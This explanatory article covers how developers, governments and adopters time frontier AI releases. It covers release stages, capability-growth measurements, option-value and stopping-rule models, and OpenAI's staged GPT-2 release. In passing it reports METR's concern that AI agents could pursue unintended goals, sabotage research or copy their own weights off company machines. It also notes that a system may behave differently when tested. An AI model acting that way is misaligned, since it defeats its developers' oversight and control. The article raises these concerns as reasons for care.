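# When to release frontier AI: how developers and governments time the deployment of fast-improving systems

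## What is being timed, and why speed makes it hard

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and few models remain so for long. On September 1, 2026, the American developer Anthropic released one such model, Claude Fable 5.1. Sixty-four days later, the Chinese developer Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored about as high on an index of general capability and was free for anyone to download. By December 3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead of both.

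In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted those days to measure how far freely downloadable models trail the others. The count also shows why a release date is hard to choose. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5.1 back for nine more weeks of testing, it would have released the model about when a rough equivalent became free. A hospital that signed a three-year contract for Fable 5.1 in September would have had a superseded model by December, meaning one that still worked but that a better technology had made obsolete. How much this harms the hospital depends on its upgrade capture, the share of later progress that an installed system can take up without a new large investment.

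Releasing a system early may bring its benefits sooner, let the developer learn from real use and spread the means of defence more widely. The developer may also use a delay to test the system more, strengthen its safeguards and improve the product.

### Release, permission and adoption

People often use "deploying" a model to mean three different decisions, each made by a different party. The developer decides on release, meaning whether outsiders may use the model and which ones. A government decides whether to permit or object to that release. An organisation decides on adoption, meaning whether to commit to using the model in its own operations.

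These decisions can come years apart, and making one does not decide the others. For example, an official can raise no objection to a model without finding it fit for reading X-rays, and a hospital that waits to use it does not slow the developer.

The government's role is the least settled. Makers of cars, toys and medical devices routinely test their products before sale. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by METR (a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do), grants that this works well where the main danger is to the customer. American rules for frontier models are unfinished. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes requirements for independent audits slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and wrangling in Congress, while companies decide what access outside evaluators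 get. A government's decision may therefore be a licence, a review window (a fixed period in which officials may examine a model before wider release), or an objection that the developer is free to ignore.

Developers also know more than buyers and governments about which models are coming. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026, and their report of November 5 listed three recent models that the company was using internally and had not released. Training of the three had ended in July, in August to September and in September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A developer in that position can compare the model it is about to release with a successor it already has, but a hospital can't, and a government can only if somebody tells it about the successor. The difference between what a developer uses and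 what the public can use is the internal-public gap. Because of it, the last to find out whether something better is weeks away is usually the buyer, who most needs to know.

### From the end of training to open weights

Training gives the developer a file of learned numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

Internal deployment usually comes next, when the developer's own staff and systems use the model before outsiders have it. In a limited release, the developer gives access only to outside organisations it has chosen. In a general release, anyone who signs up or pays can send requests to the model, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. Some developers go on to an open-weight release, publishing the weights so that anyone can copy, run and modify them. A developer may skip some of these steps. In a staged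 release, it plans the steps with a check between each one and the next.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, records in its database how widely each model has been released. It lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as available through the developer's servers, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as having open weights without restriction, and Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 31B as having open weights with restricted use. The "restricted use" label can mislead because, although a licence may forbid certain uses, Google cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded.

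According to METR, whether a developer can reverse a step depends on what creates the risk. Stopping internal use ends the danger from staff using the model, and taking the model off public servers ends the danger from malicious customers. The danger from merely having the model is harder to end, because a thief can steal the weights even if nobody is using the model and training has stopped. The developer has to guard the weights unless it deletes them. After an open-weight release, deleting them doesn't help because other people already have copies.

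Even a release on the developer's own servers is only partly reversible. Withdrawing a model ends access but doesn't undo its effects. An attacker who used it to find a software flaw still knows about the flaw. Withdrawal also disrupts more customers as time passes, because more of them build their work around the model. In practice, a developer is more likely to fix a model than to withdraw it. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling Sol in November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman admitted that the company had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with". The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that most of the feedback on Astra was negative. OpenAI can put a better version on its servers for every customer at once. If it had published the weights, it could only have published new ones and hoped that people switched.

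A model can also be dangerous before its public release. METR pointed out in January 2025 that employees could secretly misuse a powerful model, and that AI agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves) could pursue unintended goals, sabotage research or copy their own weights off the company's machines. Some of this can happen during training. METR concluded that developers should test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. Delaying general release while staff keep using the model therefore postpones only part of the risk.

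### How fast the frontier moves

One measure of the pace is how long the best model keeps its lead. Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for roughly a year after March 2023, and the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. After Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times by about mid-2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, as the news site The Decoder reported from Epoch's data.

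Losing the lead now matters less than it used to, even when it happens after only seven weeks. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. At that rate, the top score rises about two points in seven weeks. That is much less than the width of Epoch's uncertainty range for a single model, GPT-5.5, which runs from 155 to 166. An adopter who buys the leading model and sees it overtaken two months later has probably lost very little, but will have fallen far behind if they are still using it after two years.

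METR instead measures the pace by the length of the tasks that models can do. It has skilled people attempt software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the model's time horizon as the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model runs. GPT-5, for instance, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

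Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. The recent pace is faster, at one doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. At that pace, the horizon would double three times during a one-year delay, an eightfold increase.

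On May 8, 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In January, METR (2026) had raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but in February METR (2026) was already calling the enlarged set nearly saturated, meaning that the best models were passing almost everything in it. When a model fails so few tasks, its 50% point is hard to locate. Cotra adds that the human times for many of the long tasks are guesses, because nobody has measured them. Her example is Claude Opus 4.6, which has an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

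Outside checks suggest that the growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This check should be given limited weight because it is a blog post whose code was mostly written by an AI, and it did not test for the bias that would arise if stronger people attempted the harder tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) raises a different problem. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, it finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for a model. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore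 much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both appear as tenfold gains on the chart.

METR published a new round of measurements on November 20, using far longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Models kept improving at work that a computer can check, but when METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports.

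People disagree about how much of this speed reaches ordinary work. METR's Anthropic report found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so few outsiders can check this finding. OpenAI has published more. Its *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. That is fast improvement, but 46% is much lower than METR's chart suggests, since a model with a 12-hour horizon should complete well over half of such tasks. The most likely reason, which METR itself gives, is that its tasks are cleaner than real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes further and argues that the gap between the charts and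 real use inside OpenAI and Google is growing. If he is right, an adopter who waits for the next model will gain less from it than the benchmark scores suggest.

The last figure that matters for timing is the open-weight lag, the time from when a capability first appears publicly in a model on a developer's servers to when it appears in a model anyone can download. Epoch AI estimates that this lag has averaged four months since January 2026. The lag is longer for hacking and other cyber skills, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which gives the lag for the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index.

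| Measured by | Model and skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026, general | 4 months on average |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general, at release on November 4 | 64 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general, on December 3 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, general, at release on December 1 | 175 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro appears twice because the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so any single figure depends on the date of measurement. Epoch's average may also understate how far open models lag. It corresponds to 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

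The lag gives a developer a rough idea of how long holding a model back could keep a capability from the general public, if no competitor with a closed model releases first. That time could be longer than the lag for two reasons. Raschka counts from public release, and developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Withholding a model also prevents outsiders from distilling it, which means training another model on its outputs, and this may slow them down. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports a wide belief that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distillation, though several of them deny it. It also reports an estimate that tighter defences against distillation could help push the lag to nine months.

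### Five questions for every case

A software company's release date and an air force's purchase order look like different subjects. Five questions make them comparable.

1. Who decided, and when? The date matters as much as the name, because a choice that looks reckless in December may have been sensible on what people knew in June.
2. What would waiting have bought? Sometimes it is a specific thing, such as a finished test or a repaired fault. Sometimes it is only the right to decide later with better information, whose worth is the option value of waiting.
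3. What would waiting have cost? The bill may fall on people who had no part in the decision, such as patients who go without a treatment or companies whose software stays open to attack.
4. Could the step be undone? A contract may be as hard to escape as an open-weight release, so the answer has to cover money and habits as well as files.
5. What happened next? This is the easiest question to answer and the easiest to misuse. A model released too early may do no harm by luck, and after a delay nobody can observe the harm that it prevented.

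## Calculating when to wait

A decision-maker can sometimes quantify the benefits and drawbacks of waiting, using a method economists worked out decades ago. Nathan Rosenberg, an economic historian, pointed out in 1976 that a firm may sensibly turn down a profitable new machine because it expects a better one soon, so rapid progress can slow the spread of a technology. Yves Balcer and Steven Lippman turned this into a rule in 1984. In their model, a firm buys the best technology on the market once the gap between that technology and its own reaches a threshold, which depends on how fast the firm expects technology to improve. If progress stalls, the firm may buy a machine it previously refused.

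In 1986 Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel studied irreversible investments whose value fluctuates. An investor who commits gives up the value of being able to wait, known as option value. They found that, under plausible assumptions, a project may have to be worth about twice its cost before investing is better than waiting. In 1997 Steven Grenadier and Allen Weiss extended the approach to a firm facing a series of innovations, where adopting one affects what the firm can do with the next.

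### An adopter facing a moving frontier

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies this approach to organisations adopting AI. In its model, an organisation can deploy now, wait, or run a pilot, a limited trial that lets it learn without committing. Gaurav Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and business software, and he discloses that he may hold investments that the subject affects. That is a reason to be careful with his framing and choice of numbers, but anyone can check the algebra by hand.

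The model has two dates, today and tomorrow, which could be a year apart. An organisation with skill k, using AI of capability m, earns A × k × m at each date. The numbers in the right-hand column below are invented to keep the sums easy. They could be millions of dollars for a hospital considering using AI to read its scans.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| m₀ | Capability of the best AI today | 10 |
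| M | Capability of the best AI tomorrow, unknown today | 10 or 30, equally likely |
| k₀ | The organisation's present skill at using AI | 1 |
| A | Economic importance of the work | 1 |
| I | Sunk cost of full deployment, which the organisation cannot recover | 18 |
| δ | Discount factor, the value today of one dollar tomorrow | 0.9 |
| ρ | Upgrade capture, from 0 to 1 | left open |
| d | Skill gained by deploying | 0 |
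| ℓ | Skill gained from a pilot | 0.3 |
| p | Cost of the pilot | 1 |

Upgrade capture, ρ, matters most here. A system installed today will perform tomorrow like AI of capability m₀ + ρ(M − m₀). With ρ at 0 the system stays as it was on the day of purchase, and with ρ at 1 it keeps up with the frontier. ρ counts only improvement that doesn't require paying the sunk cost again. It is high if the hospital's supplier can put a better model behind the same screen, and low if each new version means rebuilding connections, retraining staff and repeating safety checks.

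Deploying today costs 18 and earns 10 straight away, a loss of 8. Tomorrow's AI will be worth 20 on average, 10 more than today's, and the installed system picks up the share ρ of that gain:

Deploy = 10 − 18 + 0.9 × (10 + 10ρ) = 1 + 9ρ

A hospital that waits earns nothing today. Tomorrow it looks at what is on the market. If AI is still at 10, the hospital keeps its money, because paying 18 to earn 10 makes no sense. If AI has reached 30, it pays 18 and clears 12:

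Wait = 0.9 × (½ × 0 + ½ × 12) = 5.4

The hospital should therefore buy now only if ρ is above about 0.49, that is, if its system can pick up roughly half of the coming progress without a new installation.

Most of that 5.4 comes from being able to refuse. If the hospital had to sign today for an installation tomorrow, it would pay 18 for something worth 20 on average and could expect only 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The right to look first and then refuse adds 3.6, which is the option value of waiting. This value exists because the future is uncertain. If the hospital knew that tomorrow's AI would be worth exactly 20, waiting would be worth 1.8 and deploying would be better at any ρ above 0.09. Tewari proves more generally that if uncertainty about the frontier grows while its average stays the same, the values of waiting and piloting rise or stay the same, and the value of deploying doesn't change.

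The pilot costs 1 and earns nothing today, but it teaches the hospital which scans to hand over, how to catch errors and who should deal with the exceptions. Suppose this raises the hospital's skill by 30%. AI at 30 would then earn it 39, for a profit of 21, and AI at 10 would earn 13, still too little to justify spending 18:

Pilot = −1 + 0.9 × (½ × 0 + ½ × 21) = 8.45

When a pilot is available, deploying at once is the best choice only if ρ is above 0.83. The hospital could pay up to 4.05 for the pilot before plain waiting became better. Both results assume that the skill gained in the pilot still applies after a change of model. Tewari warns that a polished demonstration may produce nothing that carries over to the next system. In the example, such a pilot would be worth 4.4, which is less than doing nothing.

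The pilot does so well partly because the example assumes that the hospital learns nothing from deployment. That is hard to believe, since a hospital that uses AI on every scan should learn at least as much as one that tries it on a few. If deployment also raises skill by 30%, its value becomes 3.7 + 11.7ρ, and the ρ needed to beat the pilot falls from 0.83 to 0.41. A hospital manager using the model should probably spend more time on this assumption than on forecasts of the frontier.

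Suppose forecasters become more optimistic and add 5 to both possible futures, so that tomorrow's AI will be worth 15 or 35. The value of waiting rises by 0.9 × ½ × 5 = 2.25, because the hospital still buys only in the good case, which is now worth 5 more. The value of deploying rises by 0.9 × ρ × 5, which is only 0.9 if ρ is 0.2. The prospect of faster progress has made AI more attractive but raised the value of waiting more than the value of deploying, which Tewari calls the AI waiting paradox. When the organisation learns nothing from deployment, faster progress favours waiting over deploying if the chance that the organisation will want to buy tomorrow (one half here) is greater than ρ.

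This would change hardly any hospital's decision, because the ρ at which deploying beats waiting has barely moved, from 0.489 to 0.493. A hospital with a ρ of 0.2 was already better off waiting, by 2.6, and now it is better off by 3.95. The table shows that other changes to the example matter much more. Its last row uses Tewari's simplest way of including competition, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the value of waiting and of piloting.

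| Case | Deploy | Wait | Pilot | ρ needed to beat waiting | ρ needed to beat the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 + 9ρ | 5.4 | 8.45 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Tomorrow's AI certain to be 20 | 1 + 9ρ | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| Both futures better by 5 | 1 + 13.5ρ | 7.65 | 12.05 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Deploying also raises skill by 30% | 3.7 + 11.7ρ | 5.4 | 8.45 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Any delay loses 3 to competitors | 1 + 9ρ | 2.4 | 5.45 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

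Tewari's illustration uses different numbers and a smooth range of possible futures. When the expected improvement in the frontier is 80%, an organisation with a ρ of 0.2 should run a pilot, which is worth 0.117, compared with 0.014 for waiting and a loss of 0.098 for deploying. With a ρ of 0.8, deploying is worth 0.358 and is the best option by a wide margin. Two organisations with the same forecast for AI can therefore be right to make different choices. As expected progress rises, the ρ needed for deployment first falls, because there is more progress to capture, and then rises as the pilot becomes more valuable. Tewari presents this U-shape as a feature of his numbers, not a general law.

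He also works out a version without the pilot, in which the frontier moves continuously and the organisation can act at any moment. As in McDonald and Siegel's work, the organisation waits until the value of deploying reaches a certain multiple of its cost. With his discount rate of 10% and frontier growth of 2.5% a year, the multiple is about 1.9 if the frontier's volatility is 20% a year and about 2.4 if it is 30%. This version fits AI badly because it requires the value of the frontier to grow more slowly than the discount rate (otherwise the sums become infinite), and the AI frontier doesn't grow that slowly.

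The two-date model has a different weakness, which is that it ignores improvements after the second date. A real hospital will find next year that another improvement is on the way. If it repeats the calculation every year, it may put off buying for a long time and lose the income from each year of use. The gap between the dates also matters. Over a typical seven-week lead, M stays close to m₀ and waiting gains little, but over a three-year contract a low ρ hurts.

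Nobody has measured ρ across a range of organisations, and Tewari says his figures are illustrations, not estimates. He also assumes that a high ρ has no drawbacks, though he grants that building a system with replaceable parts can make it slower, more complicated and more expensive. For now the model is most useful for working out what an adopter should find out before signing a contract. Even when a supplier promises free upgrades, only the adopter can work out what checking and installing them will cost.

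### When waiting makes the release safer

Unlike the hospital, which waits for a better product, a developer may wait because its product is becoming safer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) calculates when to release superintelligence, an extreme case in which AI is far more capable than people. He compares releasing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

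In his model, people now alive have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. A launch with a failure risk of x then raises average life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. The limit is this high mostly because of the 1,400-year estimate. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

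But nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching. Safety research may reduce the risk in the meantime, while people go on dying of other causes. A simplified version of Bostrom's model turns this into a stopping rule with three quantities:

- P is the chance that a release made now ends in disaster.
- s is the rate at which safety work reduces P. At 50% a year, a tenth of a year of work removes about 5% of whatever risk is left.
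- m is the rate at which waiting destroys the value of a successful release. For Bostrom this is the death rate, 1 in 40 or 2.5% a year, because people who die before the launch get nothing from it.

If success is worth 1 today and disaster is worth 0, releasing now is worth 1 − P. Waiting a little longer has two effects. It loses m × (1 − P), because the prize shrinks, and it gains s × P, because the risk shrinks. The developer should keep waiting as long as the gain is bigger than the loss. The two are equal when sP = m(1 − P), which rearranges to:

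Release when P = m / (m + s)

With m at 2.5% and s at 50%, the developer should release when the risk falls to 0.025 / 0.525, or 4.8%. If the risk starts at 20%, that takes ln(0.20 / 0.048) / 0.5, or about 2.9 years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

This formula is simpler than Bostrom's because it leaves out the years people live before the launch and assumes that nobody dies after a successful one. His version has m₀ − m₁ in the numerator, where m₀ is the death rate before the launch and m₁ is the much lower rate afterwards. Using m₀ − m₁ lengthens the wait by about three weeks. The way he states rates makes a bigger difference. When he writes that safety improves by 50% a year, he means that the risk halves every year, a continuous rate of about 69%, so his wait for a starting risk of 20% is 2.6 years.

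The speed of safety work affects the wait in a way that few people would guess:

| Rate of safety progress (s) | Risk at which to release | Wait from a starting risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 20% | none |
| 15% a year | 14.3% | 2.2 years |
| 30% a year | 7.7% | 3.2 years |
| 50% a year | 4.8% | 2.9 years |
| 100% a year | 2.4% | 2.1 years |
| 200% a year | 1.2% | 1.4 years |

When safety improves very quickly, the wait is short because the work is soon done. When it improves very slowly, the wait is also short, because waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the delay. In the top row, the developer releases immediately despite a one in five chance of disaster. A short wait under this rule therefore doesn't mean that a release is safe.

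The rule gives a level of risk, not a date, so the remaining wait gets shorter if safety work reduces the risk as expected. In the worked example, after one year the risk has fallen from 20% to about 12% and the wait from 2.9 years to 1.9. A reader commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong feared that a planner who reran the calculation every year would get the same delay each time and never launch. That would happen if the work kept failing and the planner kept expecting it to succeed the next year. The risk would then stay at 20% and the wait at 2.9 years.

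### How far the answer depends on the assumptions

Bostrom then adds several factors to the simple model. People may care less about distant years than near ones. Life after a successful launch may be better as well as longer. And most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them, so an extra year is probably worth less to someone who already expects centuries.

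How much these features matter depends on the pace of safety work. With a starting risk of 20% that halves each year, the waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* all fall between 1.9 and 2.6 years. With the same starting risk but safety progress of 10% a year, the wait is about eight months in the basic model and 2.6 years once Bostrom discounts the future at 3% a year. It drops to zero if life after the launch is also twice as good, then rises to 1.1 years once he allows for caution about gambles. A planner who expects the slower progress should not put much trust in any one of these numbers, and Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on them.

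He also drops the assumption that safety work proceeds at a constant rate. Before the system exists, researchers can only study weaker ones. Once they have it, they can examine it directly and use it to help with their work, so he expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. If he is right, a month of delay just after the system is finished improves safety more than a month earlier or much later. His main conclusion, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is therefore to develop the system quickly, then pause for a few months to a few years before deploying it fully. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

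The conclusion depends on the assumed burst of rapid progress. That assumption is plausible for faults that testers can find by using the finished system, but less plausible if the system behaves differently when it is being tested, because examining it then helps much less.

Bostrom's most useful addition for ordinary releases is testing. He supposes the developer doesn't know the risk, which is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Whenever safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, the developer runs a test, and the chance of failing it equals the risk at that moment. Such tests are crude, because a system with a 20% chance of causing disaster passes four times out of five. Even so, the first results are very informative. Leaving aside any safety progress, a single pass lowers the developer's average estimate of the risk from 50% to about 20%, and a second lowers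 it to about 12%.

A developer that can test its system needs a release policy rather than a fixed date, such as releasing early if the system keeps passing and holding back if it keeps failing. Bostrom notes that this works only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision. A developer that has already announced a release date benefits much less from its tests.

### Whose lives the sum includes

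Bostrom explicitly counts only the interests of people who are alive now, and leaves those of future generations for later work. This restriction strongly affects his results. In his 2003 paper on delayed technological development, where he also counted future people, he concluded that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* measured how much concern for future people would delay the launch. The commenter rebuilt the model and assumed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. With a 20% starting risk and safety progress of 10% a year, the launch moved from eight months away to 11 years away. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to about 6%. Every launch in Bostrom's main table came at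 least four years later. The method is crude, as the commenter acknowledges, because it fixes the size of the sacrifice and then uses all of it for delay, even where delay doesn't improve safety. But it shows that a little concern for future people is enough to overturn the case for hurrying. The commenter also found a mistake in the table, where one wait of 14.3 years should be about 31.4.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to the restriction and also to Bostrom's counting only years of life and their quality for the people he includes. Haggstrom thinks that most people want other things as well, and that few, if asked, would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance of living to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree to a launch, but he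 doesn't require unanimity because that would amount to a ban.

In a related criticism, Jan Kulveit argued in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that existing people want their children to grow up and humanity to carry on, so a model that leaves this out doesn't represent even the people it claims to count. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the narrow view all things considered, but regards it as one part of a more complicated ethics that is worth examining separately, as philosophers often do. He also doubts that governments give distant generations much weight, since they spend far more on current citizens than on problems like nuclear waste. His critics answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction, which seems clearly right. They also complained that he states some conclusions, including the surgery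 comparison, without repeating the condition they depend on.

In a footnote, Bostrom lets the risk in his model stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, as well as the chance that everyone does. A commenter pointed out that the simple model would then approve of killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when average life expectancy rises and was not meant to show what is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing a technology to go ahead is not. The reply is fair as far as it goes, but it means that the 97% figure gives little support to an argument for launching.

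Other readers asked what would change if medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence. Fewer people would then die during the wait, so the best launch date would be later. Bostrom agrees and includes a scenario in which the death rate falls sharply before launch, but he never estimates how likely that is.

### What a single decision-maker leaves out

Both models have one decision-maker, and nobody else reacts to what it does. Tewari subtracts a fixed loss for delay, which captures some of the pressure of competition but not how competitors respond. A real competitor may speed up because it sees an opening or slow down because it sees the leader slowing down. He leaves these interactions to future work.

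Bostrom likewise accepts that nobody controls the timing of superintelligence. He suggests that a leading developer could use its lead to take extra precautions, and that this pause would end automatically when a competitor caught up. He estimates that current leads are only a few months. The worked example called for a wait of 2.9 years, so the leader would lose its lead long before the risk fell to 4.8%. It would then have to persuade its competitors to wait too, a problem that arose in practice when developers delayed models in the autumn of 2026. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause may only move the work to less careful developers or less cooperative countries.

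Competition also changes m. Suppose a developer's commercial gain from a new model halves with every four months of delay, because an equivalent becomes free to download after about that long. Then m is about 2.1 a year, and with s still at 50%, the developer should release at any risk below about 81% under the stopping rule. But a customer who can get an equally good model elsewhere loses little when this one is late. The public's m may therefore be far lower than the developer's, so the two can agree about every risk and still want very different release dates.

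These calculations also leave out harm to third parties. The hospital in the adoption example counts only its own income, so a tumour the AI misses affects the result only if the hospital has to pay. The stopping rule counts a disaster only as the loss of the benefits. That may be enough when a disaster kills everyone who could have benefited, but it is badly wrong for a model that earns its developer money and helps a criminal attack someone else.

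To include such harm in the rule, let h be the harm to outsiders divided by the value of a successful release, and assume that the harm shrinks with delay at the same rate as the benefit. The developer should then release when P = m / ((m + s)(1 + h)). If the harm is nine times the benefit, the acceptable risk in the worked example falls from 4.8% to about 0.5%, and the wait grows from 2.9 years to 7.5.

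Third parties can also lose from delay. Patients may die because a hospital waited for a better system, and RAND, a research institute, has estimated similar losses from delaying automated vehicles. Counting these losses raises m and brings the release date forward again. An analyst who counts third parties on only one side of the calculation can therefore arrive at almost any release date.

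## OpenAI's staged releases, from GPT-2 to gpt-oss

In February 2019 OpenAI had finished GPT-2, a language model that could write poetry and a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense, which was impressive at the time. The company feared malicious use, so it withheld the full model and let a few news outlets try a demonstration, as Nolan recounts in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025). It publicly released only the weights of a smaller version, which had 124 million parameters compared with the full model's 1.5 billion.

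According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to large language models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that OpenAI did not announce until May that it would release GPT-2 in stages. At each stage, OpenAI published the weights of a larger version of the model. The credibility scores in the table come from a Cornell University survey that asked people how believable they found each version's text.

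| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility, out of 10 | Published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not given | A paper on GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | Sample texts from the larger versions and a basic detector |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 | A report on the release and a model contract for sharing models privately |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | A better detector |

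Between stages, OpenAI watched how people used the published versions. It also worked with four research groups, which had access to the unreleased full model as well as the 774-million-parameter version. Cornell studied whether people believed the model's text, the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists could use the model, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas studied whether software could detect the text.

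In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked out some of the better samples. The Middlebury researchers showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for four different ideologies. By November, though, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, and it admitted that it couldn't see every threat.

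Nolan reports that many academic researchers thought the danger was overblown and that some suspected a publicity stunt. One AI publication urged OpenAI in an open letter to release the full model, arguing that its importance outweighed the risks. The lack of misuse by November fits the critics' view, but it is weak evidence because the most capable version was still unavailable.

### Whether the nine months bought anything

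OpenAI's delay couldn't stop others from building the same model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. According to CSET, an independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he had also replicated the model and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI.

Yet in August OpenAI reported that nobody had published a model of GPT-2's full size. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had decided against releasing the large version. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the larger versions of their own text generator, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a version about as large as those already available. The delay worked for its first six months because other groups held back too, a possibility that the calculations in the previous section leave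 out.

The last three months of GPT-2's staged release achieved much less than the earlier ones. OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had published larger language models since August, but it kept to its plan so that the field would have a complete example of a staged release.

OpenAI could have learned most of what it did without publishing the smaller versions first, because its partners could survey readers and test detectors using the unreleased model in private. Only the search for real misuse needed public versions, and it found very little. Detection research also influenced the decision less than one might expect. In August OpenAI had written that a useful detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The detector it published in November caught about 95% of the full model's text, and OpenAI released the model even though it considered that rate too low for a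 detector used alone.

OpenAI went ahead mainly because the last stage seemed to add little. The credibility score had risen by 0.65 points from the 355-million version to the 774-million one, but by only 0.19 from that version to the full model. This was a sensible way to use staged release, because OpenAI couldn't take back a version it had published but could still wait before publishing a larger one.

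The delay also had few drawbacks. Developers built a code-completion tool and a popular demonstration website on GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the full model. A few months of restraint, some research on detection and an example for other developers probably outweighed those drawbacks, even if the danger was smaller than OpenAI feared.

Later developers couldn't count on the same restraint, or even on keeping control of their own weights. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on hosted servers before the planned release of its weights, but someone leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). A researcher who depends on a developer for early access also has a reason not to embarrass it, so *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access.

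### The argument for releasing early and often

OpenAI kept its next major model, GPT-3, on its own servers. It began giving selected developers and researchers access in June 2020, and had dropped the waiting list by March 2022. Each stage gave more people access, whereas GPT-2's stages had released larger versions of the model. OpenAI could also monitor how people used GPT-3 and revoke their access.

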